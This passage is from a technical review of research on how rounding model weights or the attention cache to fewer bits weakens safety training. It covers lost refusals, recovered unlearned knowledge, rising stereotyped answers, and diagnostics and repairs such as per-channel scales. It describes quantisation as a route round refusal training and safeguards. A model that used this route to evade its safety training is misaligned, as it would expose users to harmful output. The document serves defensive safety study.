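Refusal training and unlearning can both suppress an answer without deleting the knowledge behind it. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions about selected famous people. Training lowered its score on these questions from 76.4 to 25.7, and quantising it to 4 bits raised the score to 47.3. Under adversarial prompts, quantisation raised the score from 34.2 to 66.9, close to the original model's 77.7. The trained model could still fill in blanks about these people at full precision, so training had not deleted the knowledge.

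Ordinary refusal training should be more durable because it covers many kinds of request and often begins with supervised fine-tuning, which changes most of the weights. In Kadadekar's comparison, the 4-bit format Q4_K_M barely changed refusal rates. If 4-bit rounding erased refusal training, quantised chat models would answer harmful requests about as readily as models without safety training.

The losses are larger when developers round activations as well as weights. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice safety test. The model scored 50.3 before fine-tuning and 62.6 after it, but only 54.8 with 4-bit weights and activations under QuaRot. This looks like a partial return to the model's behaviour before fine-tuning. Plain rounding cut the score to 37.5 and also ruined the model's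 general ability. Erasing the fine-tuning cannot explain a score so far below 50.3, so general damage must account for at least part of the fall.

Ordinary refusals therefore suppress answers much as unlearning does, but there is little evidence that 4-bit rounding usually erases them. A small safety update late in training is more at risk, especially if the weights were already on allowed values before it or its refusals have thin margins. A developer with the weights from before and after the update can see how much of its effect survives by rounding both versions and applying the earlier layer-by-layer calculation to the difference between them.

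## Measured safety losses when weights are quantised

Early tests suggested that quantised models were about as safe as the originals. Kharinaev and colleagues review several studies from 2024. One study of Qwen chat models with up to 72 billion parameters found that social biases changed little, but truthfulness dropped significantly at 2 bits with GPTQ. Another found that quantised models resisted complex jailbreaks better than the originals. Most of these studies used multiple-choice questions, which can fail to detect a loss of refusals.

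Later audits, which had models write out their answers, found larger and less consistent safety losses. Their results also provide a test of the theory. If the size of the rounding error decides which behaviours survive, formats with similar errors should cause similar losses. If margins also matter, the least certain answers should change first.

### Refusals in 51 model–format pairs

Kadadekar tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families, with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters. Each model had up to seven GGUF versions, from 16 bits down to the 2-bit Q2_K. All six also had a 4-bit GPTQ version and five had a 4-bit AWQ one, for a total of 51 model-format pairs. The baseline was the 16-bit version for the four smaller models and the 8-bit Q8_0 version for the two larger ones.

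Every pair answered the same questions. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which covers the same measurements, lists 100 plain harmful requests, 120 jailbreak prompts, 198 BBQ scenes and 50 TruthfulQA questions. Kadadekar also scored the quality of ordinary answers, partly with BERTScore, which measures how similar in meaning an answer is to a reference text.

Kadadekar calls a pair a "hidden danger" if quality stays within 2 points of the baseline, or improves, while refusals fall by at least 10 points. Nine pairs met this definition, and a tenth (Mistral 7B at Q2_K) narrowly missed the quality limit.

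| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
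| Mistral 7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ pairs are in the table. Refusal rates in the other four fell by 14 to 48 points, but their quality fell too, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. According to a judge model, neither of the K-quants Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M changed any model's refusal rate by more than 2.73 points. Kadadekar still rejects Q4_K_M for one of the six models and recommends a safety review even for Q5_K_M.

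The size of the losses depends on how refusals are counted. The 68-point fall was measured by a program that looks for standard refusal phrases; measured by a judge model, the fall is 44 points. For Mistral 7B at Q4_K_M, the judge's refusal rate was 65 points higher than the program's. Some of the smaller falls in the table might therefore be refusals that the program missed because they were worded differently, although relabelling by a second judge did not change the category of any of the ten pairs.

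Banterhearts estimates that the tests can reliably detect only changes of 18.3 points or more. Five of the ten falls are larger than that, and all five involve AWQ or GPTQ in models with at most 3.2 billion parameters.

These results weaken the explanation that GPTQ did poorly because it adjusts later weights to compensate for earlier rounding errors. AWQ makes no such adjustments, yet by the judge's count its largest change in refusals was 57 points, compared with GPTQ's 51. Both methods calibrate on sample text, but Kadadekar tested only one AWQ and one GPTQ version of each model, so the study can't show whether different sample text would have helped. *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-Aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models* compared several calibration datasets and proposes a patch to restore lost safety.

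### Other audits of harmful answers

Prasad and Pal (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine models at full precision, with 8-bit GPTQ and with 4-bit AWQ. They also varied the sampling temperature, which makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often when it is raised. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 answers from 161 combinations of model, precision and temperature.

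For seven of the nine models, attacks succeeded no more often at 4 bits than at full precision. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. It was also the model most vulnerable to attack before quantisation. This fits the margin account, because a model that already fails on nearly one attack in five probably refuses many others by only a small margin.

AWQ reduced refusals by 14 to 62 points in all five models Kadadekar tested it on. Kadadekar and Kaya used different sets of models, prompts and judges, but their results differed even for the same model, Llama 3.2 3B. Refusals fell by about 21 points in Kadadekar's GPTQ version. Kaya's GPTQ version answered 5.2 points fewer jailbreak prompts than the original, and Kaya's AWQ version showed no significant change. The quantisation method alone is therefore a poor predictor of how safe a particular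 build will be.

Kharinaev and colleagues found similar inconsistency with 1,067 difficult questions. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model labelled safe.

| Method | Bits | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP# | 4 | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| QUIP# | 2 | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.0% | 77.9% |

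QUIK, which leaves some important weights unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. AQLM and QUIP# round several weights together to the nearest entry in a list of allowed combinations. On Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was safer than QUIP# at 4 bits, even though QUIP# uses a Hadamard transform to spread out outliers before rounding.

Linguists also rated four versions of Llama. They judged 90.6% of the original model's answers safe, compared with 90.8% for the QUIK version and 78.8% for the 2-bit QUIP# version. About half of the safe answers lost with QUIP# became unsafe, and most of the rest became gibberish or repetition. A later version of the study covered 66 quantised variants, and no method was safest throughout. Methods that train a model with rounding in place also reduced safety.

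Some of the disagreement between audits may be due to chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that refusal decisions can change with the random seed even without quantisation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Prasad and Pal measured instability of up to 53.0% at temperature 1 and consider temperature a larger risk than quantisation. The combined effect of temperature and quantisation was usually smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

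### Biased answers

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, measured bias at five levels of precision, which shows more clearly how damage grows as bits are removed. They rounded the weights of three models, with 3.8 billion to about 7 billion parameters, in groups of 64. Each version answered 12,148 BBQ questions five times. The right answer to every question was "unknown".

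The table covers only questions for which the full-precision model never gave the stereotyped answer in five attempts. It shows how many of these the quantised model answered with the stereotype at least once.

| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |

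Because the answers involve some randomness, the original model would probably produce a few new stereotypes if it were tested again. The 8-bit results suggest that this would happen on less than 1% of questions.

Across the three models, the average share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% at full precision to 24.2% at 3 bits, and "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that quantised models lose their trained ability to withhold judgement and fall back on stereotypes learned earlier.

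Noise with no preference for stereotypes could explain much of this. On questions where the original models nearly always chose the stereotype, the 3-bit versions chose it less often, 70.6% of the time instead of 95.8%. But the original models were unbiased on 71–92% of questions, so noise had far more unbiased answers to change than stereotyped ones. Symmetric noise lowers a high refusal rate in the same way.

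Mistral's result is harder to explain, because at 3 bits it chose the stereotype more than a third of the time. Random choices among the three possible answers would bring the share to only a third. The stereotyped answer was probably often ranked second, so a small error could move it into first place.

In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested whether uncertain answers change first. They quantised ten models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in five ways each and compared 5.1 million answers across 13 bias tests. They measured uncertainty by how evenly the original model spread its probability over the possible answers.

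Quantisation changed 10–20% of the most uncertain answers, depending on the test, but less than 2% of the most confident ones in most tests. When Hua and colleagues trained models to be less certain before quantising them, more answers changed. That training may also have altered other things, but this is the best evidence that the margin account applies to a safety behaviour. Applying the account requires only the full-precision model's probabilities.

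Average bias scores often hid changes in individual answers. In one test, 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall score. Results for particular groups could still change a lot. On BBQ, biased answers about men rose by 18.6% in one 4-bit version of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, while biased answers about short people fell by 14.1% in a 4-bit version of the 14-billion-parameter model.

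Hua and colleagues found almost no significant change in average bias on BBQ, while Rath and Maliakkal found a clear rise on the same benchmark. One likely reason is that the two studies collected answers differently. Hua and colleagues compared the probabilities of the complete answer texts, and "unknown" had almost no chance of being selected. The models were in effect choosing between two people, so changes in either direction could cancel out in the average. Rath and Maliakkal had the models write the letter of their answer. At full precision, the models chose "unknown" about three-quarters of the time, so quantisation could turn many unbiased answers into biased ones.

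### Quality scores as a stand-in for safety

Kadadekar's ten pairs show how screening for quality first can fail. BERTScore rose in five of them, and it rose most in the pair that lost the most refusals. Banterhearts suggests that a compliant answer resembles a reference text more closely than a short refusal does, but this would explain the rise only if the original model had refused some questions in the quality test.

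Kadadekar also checked whether quality and safety rise and fall together across the formats of each model. In all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the relationship was positive for some models and negative for others. If the measures were unrelated, the signs for the six models would all agree only once in 32 times, so about 35 of the 36 pairings would be mixed by chance alone. The result does rule out a strong relationship that holds for every model.

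Perplexity was a similarly poor guide to bias across models in Rath and Maliakkal's tests, although it generally rose along with bias as they removed bits from any one model. It rose by 10.5% in the 4-bit Phi and by 10.2% in the 3-bit Mistral. Of the questions each model had answered without bias before quantisation, 3.4% got biased answers from the 4-bit Phi and 17.7% from the 3-bit Mistral. A developer who accepted only rises below 10.4% would have rejected the Phi model and approved the Mistral one.

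Kaya's results also show that the loss in text prediction doesn't reliably indicate how much refusals change. Of the three models tested, Llama 3.2 3B lost the least ability to predict text at 4 bits, but it had the largest change in how often it answered jailbreak prompts. In Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 worsened text prediction more than any other working format but left harmful answers almost unchanged. A small loss of quality therefore isn't enough to approve a quantised model, although a large loss is a good reason to reject one.

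### Warning signs inside the models

Kadadekar searched the 17 full-precision, AWQ and GPTQ versions for internal changes that could identify the dangerous ones. He first checked the refusal direction, which barely moved. Its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.97 in every quantised version.

A model's refusal rate can therefore fall by more than 60 points while its refusal direction barely changes. Cosine similarity ignores how far the vectors for harmful prompts lie along that direction, which is closer to what the margin measures. Changes in the model's confidence and its uncertainty about the first token didn't identify the dangerous versions either.

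In the most promising check, Kadadekar selected the 5% of neurons (individual entries of the internal vectors) in each layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Quantisation errors were 1.39 times as large in these neurons as in the others, which goes against the assumption that error is the same everywhere. But the ratio didn't distinguish the dangerous versions from the rest.

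It is also too small to explain the worst losses through random noise alone. If 1.39 describes the typical size of the error, it amounts to losing about half a bit of precision. In the earlier example with a margin of 4 and a typical error of 1.6, it would raise the chance of a flip from 0.6% to 3.6%.

These checks had little chance of finding a reliable warning sign because they had no safe quantised version for comparison. Refusal rates had fallen by at least 12 points in all eleven quantised versions. The analysis did not include the K-quants that kept their refusals.

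Changes in the wording of refusals were more informative. The dangerous versions tended to replace their standard refusal openings with many different ones. A score based on these changes flagged all ten dangerous pairs and marked 23 of the 45 non-baseline pairs as low risk. Kadadekar derived the score's weights from the same 45 pairs, so the score needs testing on other models. It also requires the quantised model's answers to harmful prompts, so it reduces the work of safety testing but does not predict the result in advance.

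The size of the error on a given text may be easier to predict. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Web texts with large errors under one method tended to have large errors under the other, with an average correlation of 0.82. The length of the residual stream vectors in the full-precision model also helped predict which texts would have large errors. This fits error propagation theory, in which normalisation enlarges or shrinks an error depending on the vector's length. A developer might use this to estimate the typical error for each harmful prompt, but would still need to know whether the error pushes the model towards refusing or complying.

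### Formats with the same number of bits

Kaya compared three methods of quantising Llama 3.2 3B to the same format, at 4.5 bits per weight. The share of jailbreak prompts that the model answered fell by 10.3 percentage points with plain rounding and 5.2 with GPTQ, and stayed about the same with AWQ. With Qwen2.5-3B at 5 bits per weight, plain rounding increased harmful answers by 4.1 percentage points, while Q4_K_M, which takes up the same space, caused no significant change.

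A format with fewer bits sometimes preserves more refusals. Banterhearts reports that Q3_K_S, at about 3.5 bits per weight, kept more refusals than AWQ or GPTQ, at about 4 bits, in every model. AWQ uses less than one bit fewer per weight than Q4_K_M, but in measurements that appear in both Kadadekar and Banterhearts, Llama 3.2 1B refused 31.8% of harmful requests with AWQ and 90.5% with Q4_K_M.

These measurements are consistent with error bounds, because formats with the same number of bits can have different bounds, and equal bounds still allow errors in different directions. But they show that neither the number of bits nor the size of the error is enough to determine whether refusals survive. Kaya's tests with shuffled errors of the same size support this.

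The methods differ much less in their effect on average bias. Hua and colleagues found that plain 8-bit rounding significantly changed about 2% of their overall bias scores, counting changes in either direction, while the four 4-bit methods changed between 9% and 13%. GPTQ changed the fewest of the four.

### Which behaviours fail first

No study covered here compares every behaviour in the same models and formats, so any ranking of the behaviours has to combine results from different tests. The results for removed knowledge come from the unlearning experiments described earlier.

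| Behaviour | First clear loss | How consistent the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers to uncertain bias questions | 4 bits | consistent across models |
| Suppression of removed knowledge | 4 bits | strong recovery in some tests, little in others |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ, 2 to 3 bits with K-quants | varies widely between builds |
| Low average bias | 3 bits | a clear rise with one way of collecting answers |
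| Truthfulness | 2 bits | few tests |

The thresholds aren't comparable either. The first row counts any new stereotype in five attempts as a failure, while refusals have to fall by at least 10 points. Bias would fail at 3 bits under a ten-point standard, because "unknown" answers had dropped by 13 points on average. Truthfulness is last partly because it is hard to measure. Kadadekar used only 50 questions for it, and the two judges agreed on 73.8% of the answers.

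The theory correctly predicts the top rows of the table. Uncertain answers have the thinnest margins, and they change while average scores still look normal. The margin account also roughly predicts how quickly the damage should grow. Going from 4 to 3 bits about doubles the quantisation step, so the number of flips would also about double if margins were spread evenly near zero. In Rath and Maliakkal's tests, new stereotypes became 2.7 to 6.2 times as common, which suggests that many margins were just wide enough to withstand 4-bit rounding.

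The rest of the order varies between models. With AQLM at 2 bits, Llama's score on the multiple-choice SafetyBench fell by 14 points, while its share of safe written answers fell by only 4. With the same method, Mistral's SafetyBench score fell by 3 points and its share of safe written answers by 7, so a general ranking of behaviours would be wrong for one of the two models. The theory could in principle explain this reversal, but that would require measuring the margins for both behaviours in each full-precision model.

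Predictions for 2-bit models are less trustworthy. Zhou, Cao and colleagues describe two kinds of damage in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*. At 4 bits the model still works the same way, but accumulated errors make its information less precise. At 2 bits the computation can break down. The margin formula describes the first kind of damage, so a developer can't assume that a 4-bit result holds at 2 bits.

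### Larger models and models trained in 4 bits

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. The largest had 7.6 billion parameters in Kadadekar's study and 14 billion in Hua and colleagues' study. Larger models might be less at risk, as the larger reward models were in Shewale and colleagues' study, but Hua and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from size.

The prompts were mostly short and the judges mostly automatic. Kadadekar's tests had no non-English prompts or attacks spread over several turns. The choice of judge can also affect the results. In Kaya's comparison, Qwen's harmful answers increased by 6.2 points according to the automatic judge and by 19.4 points according to human labels, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Many of the disagreements involved replies cut off by the length limit just as the model began to comply.

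The main results also concern models rounded after training. Kaya converted a 16-bit Llama 3.2 3B to MXFP4, and the converted model answered jailbreak prompts at a rate 16 points lower than the original. OpenAI, by contrast, released gpt-oss-120b with its expert weights already in that format, so its safety training may have taken the rounding into account. But Kharinaev and colleagues found that training with rounding can also reduce safety, which is a reason not to assume that it did.

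## Measured safety losses when the attention cache is quantised

Quantising only the attention cache leaves the weights unchanged, so any lost refusals come from errors in the stored keys and values. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* measured these losses and tried to explain them by the error in each coordinate of the key and value vectors. This comes closer to predicting losses from error theory than the studies of weight quantisation did, since Kadadekar found no internal measurement that identified the dangerous versions.

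### Refusals lost in eleven models

The researchers tested eleven chat models, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 1,894 prompts from five sets. AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (320) contain harmful requests. XSTest (450) mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous, and IFEval (541) checks whether a model follows formatting instructions. The researchers wrote the other 63 prompts. In the main tests, each token's keys and values in each layer had their own quantisation scale. The WildGuard classifier labelled the replies and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 200.

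The main measure is the share of refusals lost. If a model refuses 80 requests at full precision and answers 8 of them after quantisation, it has lost 10% of its refusals. New refusals don't offset lost ones, so this figure can be high even when the overall refusal rate stays the same.

In the paper's best-known result, Mistral 7B with a 4-bit cache answered 50 of the 328 AdvBench requests it had previously refused, a loss of 15.2%, while its perplexity rose only 3%. But its overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%, so the quantised model must also have refused 44 requests that the original answered. This looks like noise changing decisions with thin margins in both directions, in a model that already answered more than a third of the harmful requests. The 1.2-point fall is within the ten-point threshold, so Mistral's refusals count as surviving at 4 bits.

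Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, and this time its refusal rate also fell, from 99% to 10%. Its perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000, so an ordinary quality check would have rejected the 4-bit cache. On XSTest, WildGuard labelled 97% of its replies to safe prompts as refusals, up from 5%. Gemma 2 9B lost only 0.2% of its refusals at 4 bits and 0.8% at 3 bits, but 91.8% at 2 bits.

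The next table compares refusals with perplexity at 3 bits, where the models differ most. It uses the AdvBench requests.

| Model | Perplexity, relative to full precision | Change in refusal rate (points) | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.2× | −0.8 | 1.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.3× | −17.3 | 20.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.3× | +0.4 | 17.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.5× | −0.7 | 0.8% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 2.4× | −0.4 | 2.4% |
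| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.6× | +4.8 | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.6× | −0.7 | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8× | +3.2 | 1.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.9× | −41.1 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 9.1× | −46.1 | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,700× | −79.6 | 80.6% |

Four models crossed the ten-point threshold, and three of them had the largest rises in perplexity. The paper argues that perplexity can't detect lost refusals, but on these figures perplexity misses only Yi-1.5-9B. To be more useful than perplexity, a theory would have to identify that model.

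At 3 bits, Llama refused 30.4% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 7.6% at full precision. It also "refused" 16 harmful requests when both keys and values were rounded that it answered when only the keys were rounded. These "refusals" averaged 76 characters of mostly garbled text, while the answers averaged 1,137 characters. A stable refusal rate at low precision can therefore partly reflect broken output.

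At 2 bits, ten of the eleven models lost more than half of their refusals, which is more than symmetric noise can remove on average. The other, Mistral Small 24B, lost between 42% and 50% in different runs. In the clearest case, Gemma's loss rose from 0.8% at 3 bits to 91.8% at 2 bits. Under the normal noise model, that change makes the quantisation step 7/3 times as large, which would raise the loss to at most about 15%, however the margins are distributed. Gemma's perplexity also rose from 7.7 to 2,589, the kind of breakdown that Zhou and colleagues describe at 2 bits.

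### Which parts of the cache matter

Errors in the keys caused most of the safety loss. Rounding only Qwen's keys to 4 bits removed 92.2% of its refusals, while rounding only its values removed 0.6%. Across the models, the squared error was 4 to 87 times larger in the keys than in the values. Key errors also change the attention scores before softmax, which can greatly amplify the errors when the scores are large.

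The researchers then rounded the cache to 3 bits one layer at a time, using their own 63 prompts and a single scale for the whole layer. Rounding Qwen's first layer alone removed 68.8% of its refusals. Rounding Mistral's worst layer removed 34.2%, and 12 of its 32 layers each caused a loss of more than 10%. In Gemma, no single layer caused a loss of more than 5.4%.

The two models with the largest losses at 4 bits also failed at different points in the reply. All 465 of Qwen's lost refusals differed from the original at the first token. Only 4 of Mistral's 50 did, and the median point of first difference was the sixth token. A margin measured at the first token might identify Qwen's failures but would be little use for most of Mistral's.

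Longer prompts didn't clearly increase the safety losses. Adding 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopaedic text before each request left Qwen's losses at 91–100%, while Mistral's varied between 1.5% and 13.8% with no trend. Any accumulation of error over the stored tokens was too small to detect in these tests, which used 100 requests.

Most of the study simulated the rounding, but the researchers also ran Qwen in vLLM, a program that many companies use to run language models. There, Qwen lost 30 of 99 refusals with an 8-bit floating-point cache that had two fraction bits, and 7 with one that had three. An evenly spaced 8-bit format lost only 0.2% in the simulation, so the format matters even at 8 bits.

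### The channel-geometry bound

A channel is one coordinate of the key or value vectors, and its range is the difference between its largest and smallest values. Suppose all the channels in a layer share one scale. If the largest range is R, the step at b bits is R/(2ᵇ − 1). Under the noise model, the mean squared error in every channel is then

R² / [12 · (2ᵇ − 1)²].

If each channel has its own scale, its own range R_c replaces R in this formula. Let S be the channels that refusals depend on. The share of their squared error that separate scales remove is

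1 − (mean of R_c² over the channels in S) / R².

The share of the error that separate scales remove does not depend on the number of bits. If refusals depend on one channel with a range of 1 and the largest range in the layer is 10, separate scales remove 1 − 1/100 = 0.99 of the error. If refusals depend on the channel with a range of 10, separate scales remove none of the error, because that channel already sets the shared scale. If refusals depend equally on one channel of each kind, the mean squared range is 50.5, so separate scales remove 1 − 50.5/100, or about 0.5, of the error.

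The noise model fails in the first of these examples. At 3 bits the shared step is 10/7, or about 1.43, which is wider than the small channel's whole range. If that channel's values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, they all round to zero. If they are also spread evenly over that range, the mean squared error is about half what the formula gives. Giving each channel its own scale still removes 98% of that error, so the conclusion barely changes.

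This proof covers squared error in a given set of channels. It doesn't identify those channels or show how many fewer requests the model will refuse at a given error. To connect error to refusals, the researchers assume that refusals become steadily less likely as the error in the safety channels grows. That is plausible, but it ignores the direction of the error, which determined whether compliance rose or fell in Kaya's tests.

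The best evidence for the link comes from KIVI, a cache quantiser that gives each key channel its own scale. At 4 bits, it cut the share of refusals Qwen lost from 90.3% to 13.8%, even though the mean squared error over the whole cache rose from 0.59 to 0.78. At 2 bits, it cut Llama's share from 58.1% to 17.6% with almost no change in whole-cache error. Whole-cache error therefore predicts the losses poorly, and the location of the error within the cache matters.

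A second theorem supports the paper's claim that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to noise than the vectors as a whole. If the error is equally large in every direction, a direction with 1/100 of the average squared signal has a signal-to-noise ratio 100 times lower than average. But the researchers don't measure how much signal the safety directions carry. They choose a value that would explain the gap between perplexity and refusals, so the 100 to 1,000 figure is an assumption.

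### A diagnostic and its repairs

To find where refusals are vulnerable without knowing the safety channels, the researchers compare losses with shared and separate scales. They first round each layer on its own to find the one that costs the most refusals, and count how many other layers cause substantial losses. Then they quantise the worst layer in both ways and compute

score = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales) / (refusals lost with a shared scale).

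For Qwen's first layer, a shared scale lost 33 of 48 refusals and separate scales lost 15, so the Per-Channel Reduction score is 1 − 15/33, or 54.5%. The researchers describe it as a 20-prompt test, although finding the worst layer takes at least 50 prompts. The whole procedure takes about 35 minutes on a graphics processor.

They distinguish three ways for refusals to fail:

- **Outliers crush safety.** An outlier channel sets a coarse scale that wipes out small safety channels. The score is high, and smaller groups should help.
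- **Outliers carry safety.** Refusals depend on the outlier channels themselves. The score is low, and the developer should keep the affected layers at 16 bits.
- **Damage across many layers.** Several layers each lose some refusals, so repairing one of them is not enough.

The table shows the repair the researchers chose for each main model and its effect on AdvBench. "Groups" means one scale for every 64 channels.

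| Model | Score | Cache bits | Repair | Refusals lost before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.5% | 4 | first 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 2 | groups | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 75.0% | 2 | groups | 46.2% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 87.5% | 3 | groups | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55.6% | 3 | first 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% |
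| Yi-1.5-9B | 50.0% | 3 | groups | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 88.9% | 4 | groups | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 76.9% | 4 | groups | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 4 | groups | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Groups take about 3% more cache memory than plain rounding. Protecting Qwen's two layers takes 7% more, and protecting Phi's fifteen takes 47% more.

Qwen needed its first two layers protected, while Gemma needed grouped quantisation. With the other repair, Qwen still lost 88.2% of its refusals and Gemma lost 79.2%. The layer tests alone point to the same difference, however, since one layer dominates in Qwen and none does in Gemma.

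The researchers also tried the method on OLMo 2 7B, which they had not used to develop it. The first 20 prompts produced no lost refusals, so the score was undefined. With all 63 prompts, the score was 100%. Using groups then cut lost refusals on 200 new requests from 58% to zero.

A safety instruction at the start of the conversation was simpler and sometimes worked better. At 4 bits, it cut Mistral's safety loss from 15.2% to 0.6%, as one would expect if the instruction widened the margins. At 2 bits, it increased the loss in four of the nine models, including Llama, whose loss rose from 58% to 74%.

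The score comes from the quantised model's own answers to harmful requests, so it is a short safety test that helps a developer choose a repair, not a prediction in the strict sense. One measurement in the paper comes close to a prediction. The researchers calculated how much of the rounding error in the worst layer lay along the refusal direction, and found 8.2 times as much in Qwen as in Mistral. But they compared only those two models, and Qwen's total error was already about 4.5 times Mistral's.

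### Results that don't fit

Llama's score of 70% suggests that groups should help. The success in the table is a fall from 4 lost refusals to 1, but in one 3-bit test groups raised the share of refusals lost from about 47% to 69%. The paper attributes this rise to damage across many layers, yet only 3 of Llama's 32 layers lost more than 10% of refusals on their own, fewer than in most of the other models.

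Qwen's score depends heavily on the prompts. It was 54.5% on the researchers' own prompts but 74.2% on all of AdvBench. Because the second score is above 70% and so few layers are badly affected, the paper's rules would call for the group repair, which barely helped Qwen. The rules also recommend combining both repairs for scores between 30% and 70%, but the table uses only one repair each for Qwen, Phi and Yi. The researchers therefore seem to have chosen some repairs partly based on the results.

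No model scored below 30%, the paper's threshold for a low score, so the second kind of failure remains hypothetical. The paper also gives two incompatible explanations for this failure. It first says that a shared scale already represents safety channels with large ranges well, and later that the shared scale loses their detail. The theorem fits the first explanation, but that explanation doesn't account for the lost refusals. Qwen is the paper's main example, yet rounding only the outlier channels in its first layer lost 16.1% of refusals, while rounding only the other channels lost 75.1%.

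The paper reports that the score predicted the direction of KIVI's effect in all eight models tested. But KIVI never increased the losses, so always predicting that it would help would have been just as accurate. Predicting the size of the benefit is a harder test. At 2 bits, KIVI recovered 97% of Mistral Small's lost refusals but only 22% of DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek had the higher score. Across the eight models, the correlation between score and recovery is about 0.43, which could easily be due to chance.

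Rotating the vectors gave better support for the prediction. At 2 bits, the scores correctly ranked all four models tested by how much rotation helped. Rotation cut Gemma's safety loss from 91.7% to zero but raised Qwen's from 80.2% to 92.4%, with Mistral and Llama in between. A random ranking of four models would be correct one time in 24.

In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, the same researchers, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, attribute the differences between models to how developers trained them to follow instructions, not to their architecture. They studied the same eleven models, which differ in both training and architecture, so the comparison can't show which is responsible.

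### Compressors that bound the cache error

*KVComp* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies methods from scientific compression to the cache, with an explicit limit on error. It converts a relative error bound into an absolute one for each unit of the cache. For keys, a unit is one channel over a block of tokens, and for values it is one token. The program rounds the numbers within that limit and then compresses the codes with Huffman coding, as SZ does. This saved on average 47% more memory than existing methods, with little or no loss of accuracy.

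SZ's prediction step made the compressed cache smaller, but Jiang and colleagues left it out because the program has to decompress the cache for every new token, and undoing the predictions in sequence would take too long. PackKV, a 2026 successor, also decompresses the cache as part of the attention calculation.

*AlignPred* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compresses caches that a server stores for hours or days between conversations. It rotates the vectors from related attention heads so that their coordinates match, then predicts each head's values from the heads already reconstructed. Without the rotation, predicting across heads made the files larger. There is time for prediction because the server restores a cache only once per session.

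The user chooses a relative error ε for the cache. If the cache X contains n numbers, the program limits the error in each rotated value to

η = ε · ‖X‖ / √n.

Rotation preserves length, so the error over the whole cache is at most ε times the length of X, apart from small floating-point errors. After the program rotates the vectors back, the error in a single value can exceed η, reaching up to about 11 times η in a vector of 128 entries.

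AlignPred used 37–46% less storage than an 8-bit floating-point cache with the same error. SZ3 needed 7–10% more space than AlignPred even when it used the same rotated data. Yang and colleagues also measured speed and scores on long-document tasks. The scores stayed close to the original scores at substantial compression.

They point out that most cache methods are tuned on a few tasks, so users can't tell whether a setting is accurate enough for their own. Refusal is a good example of such a task, but their experiments don't include it. Jiang and colleagues likewise describe evaluating memory, speed and accuracy on two benchmarks, but not safety.

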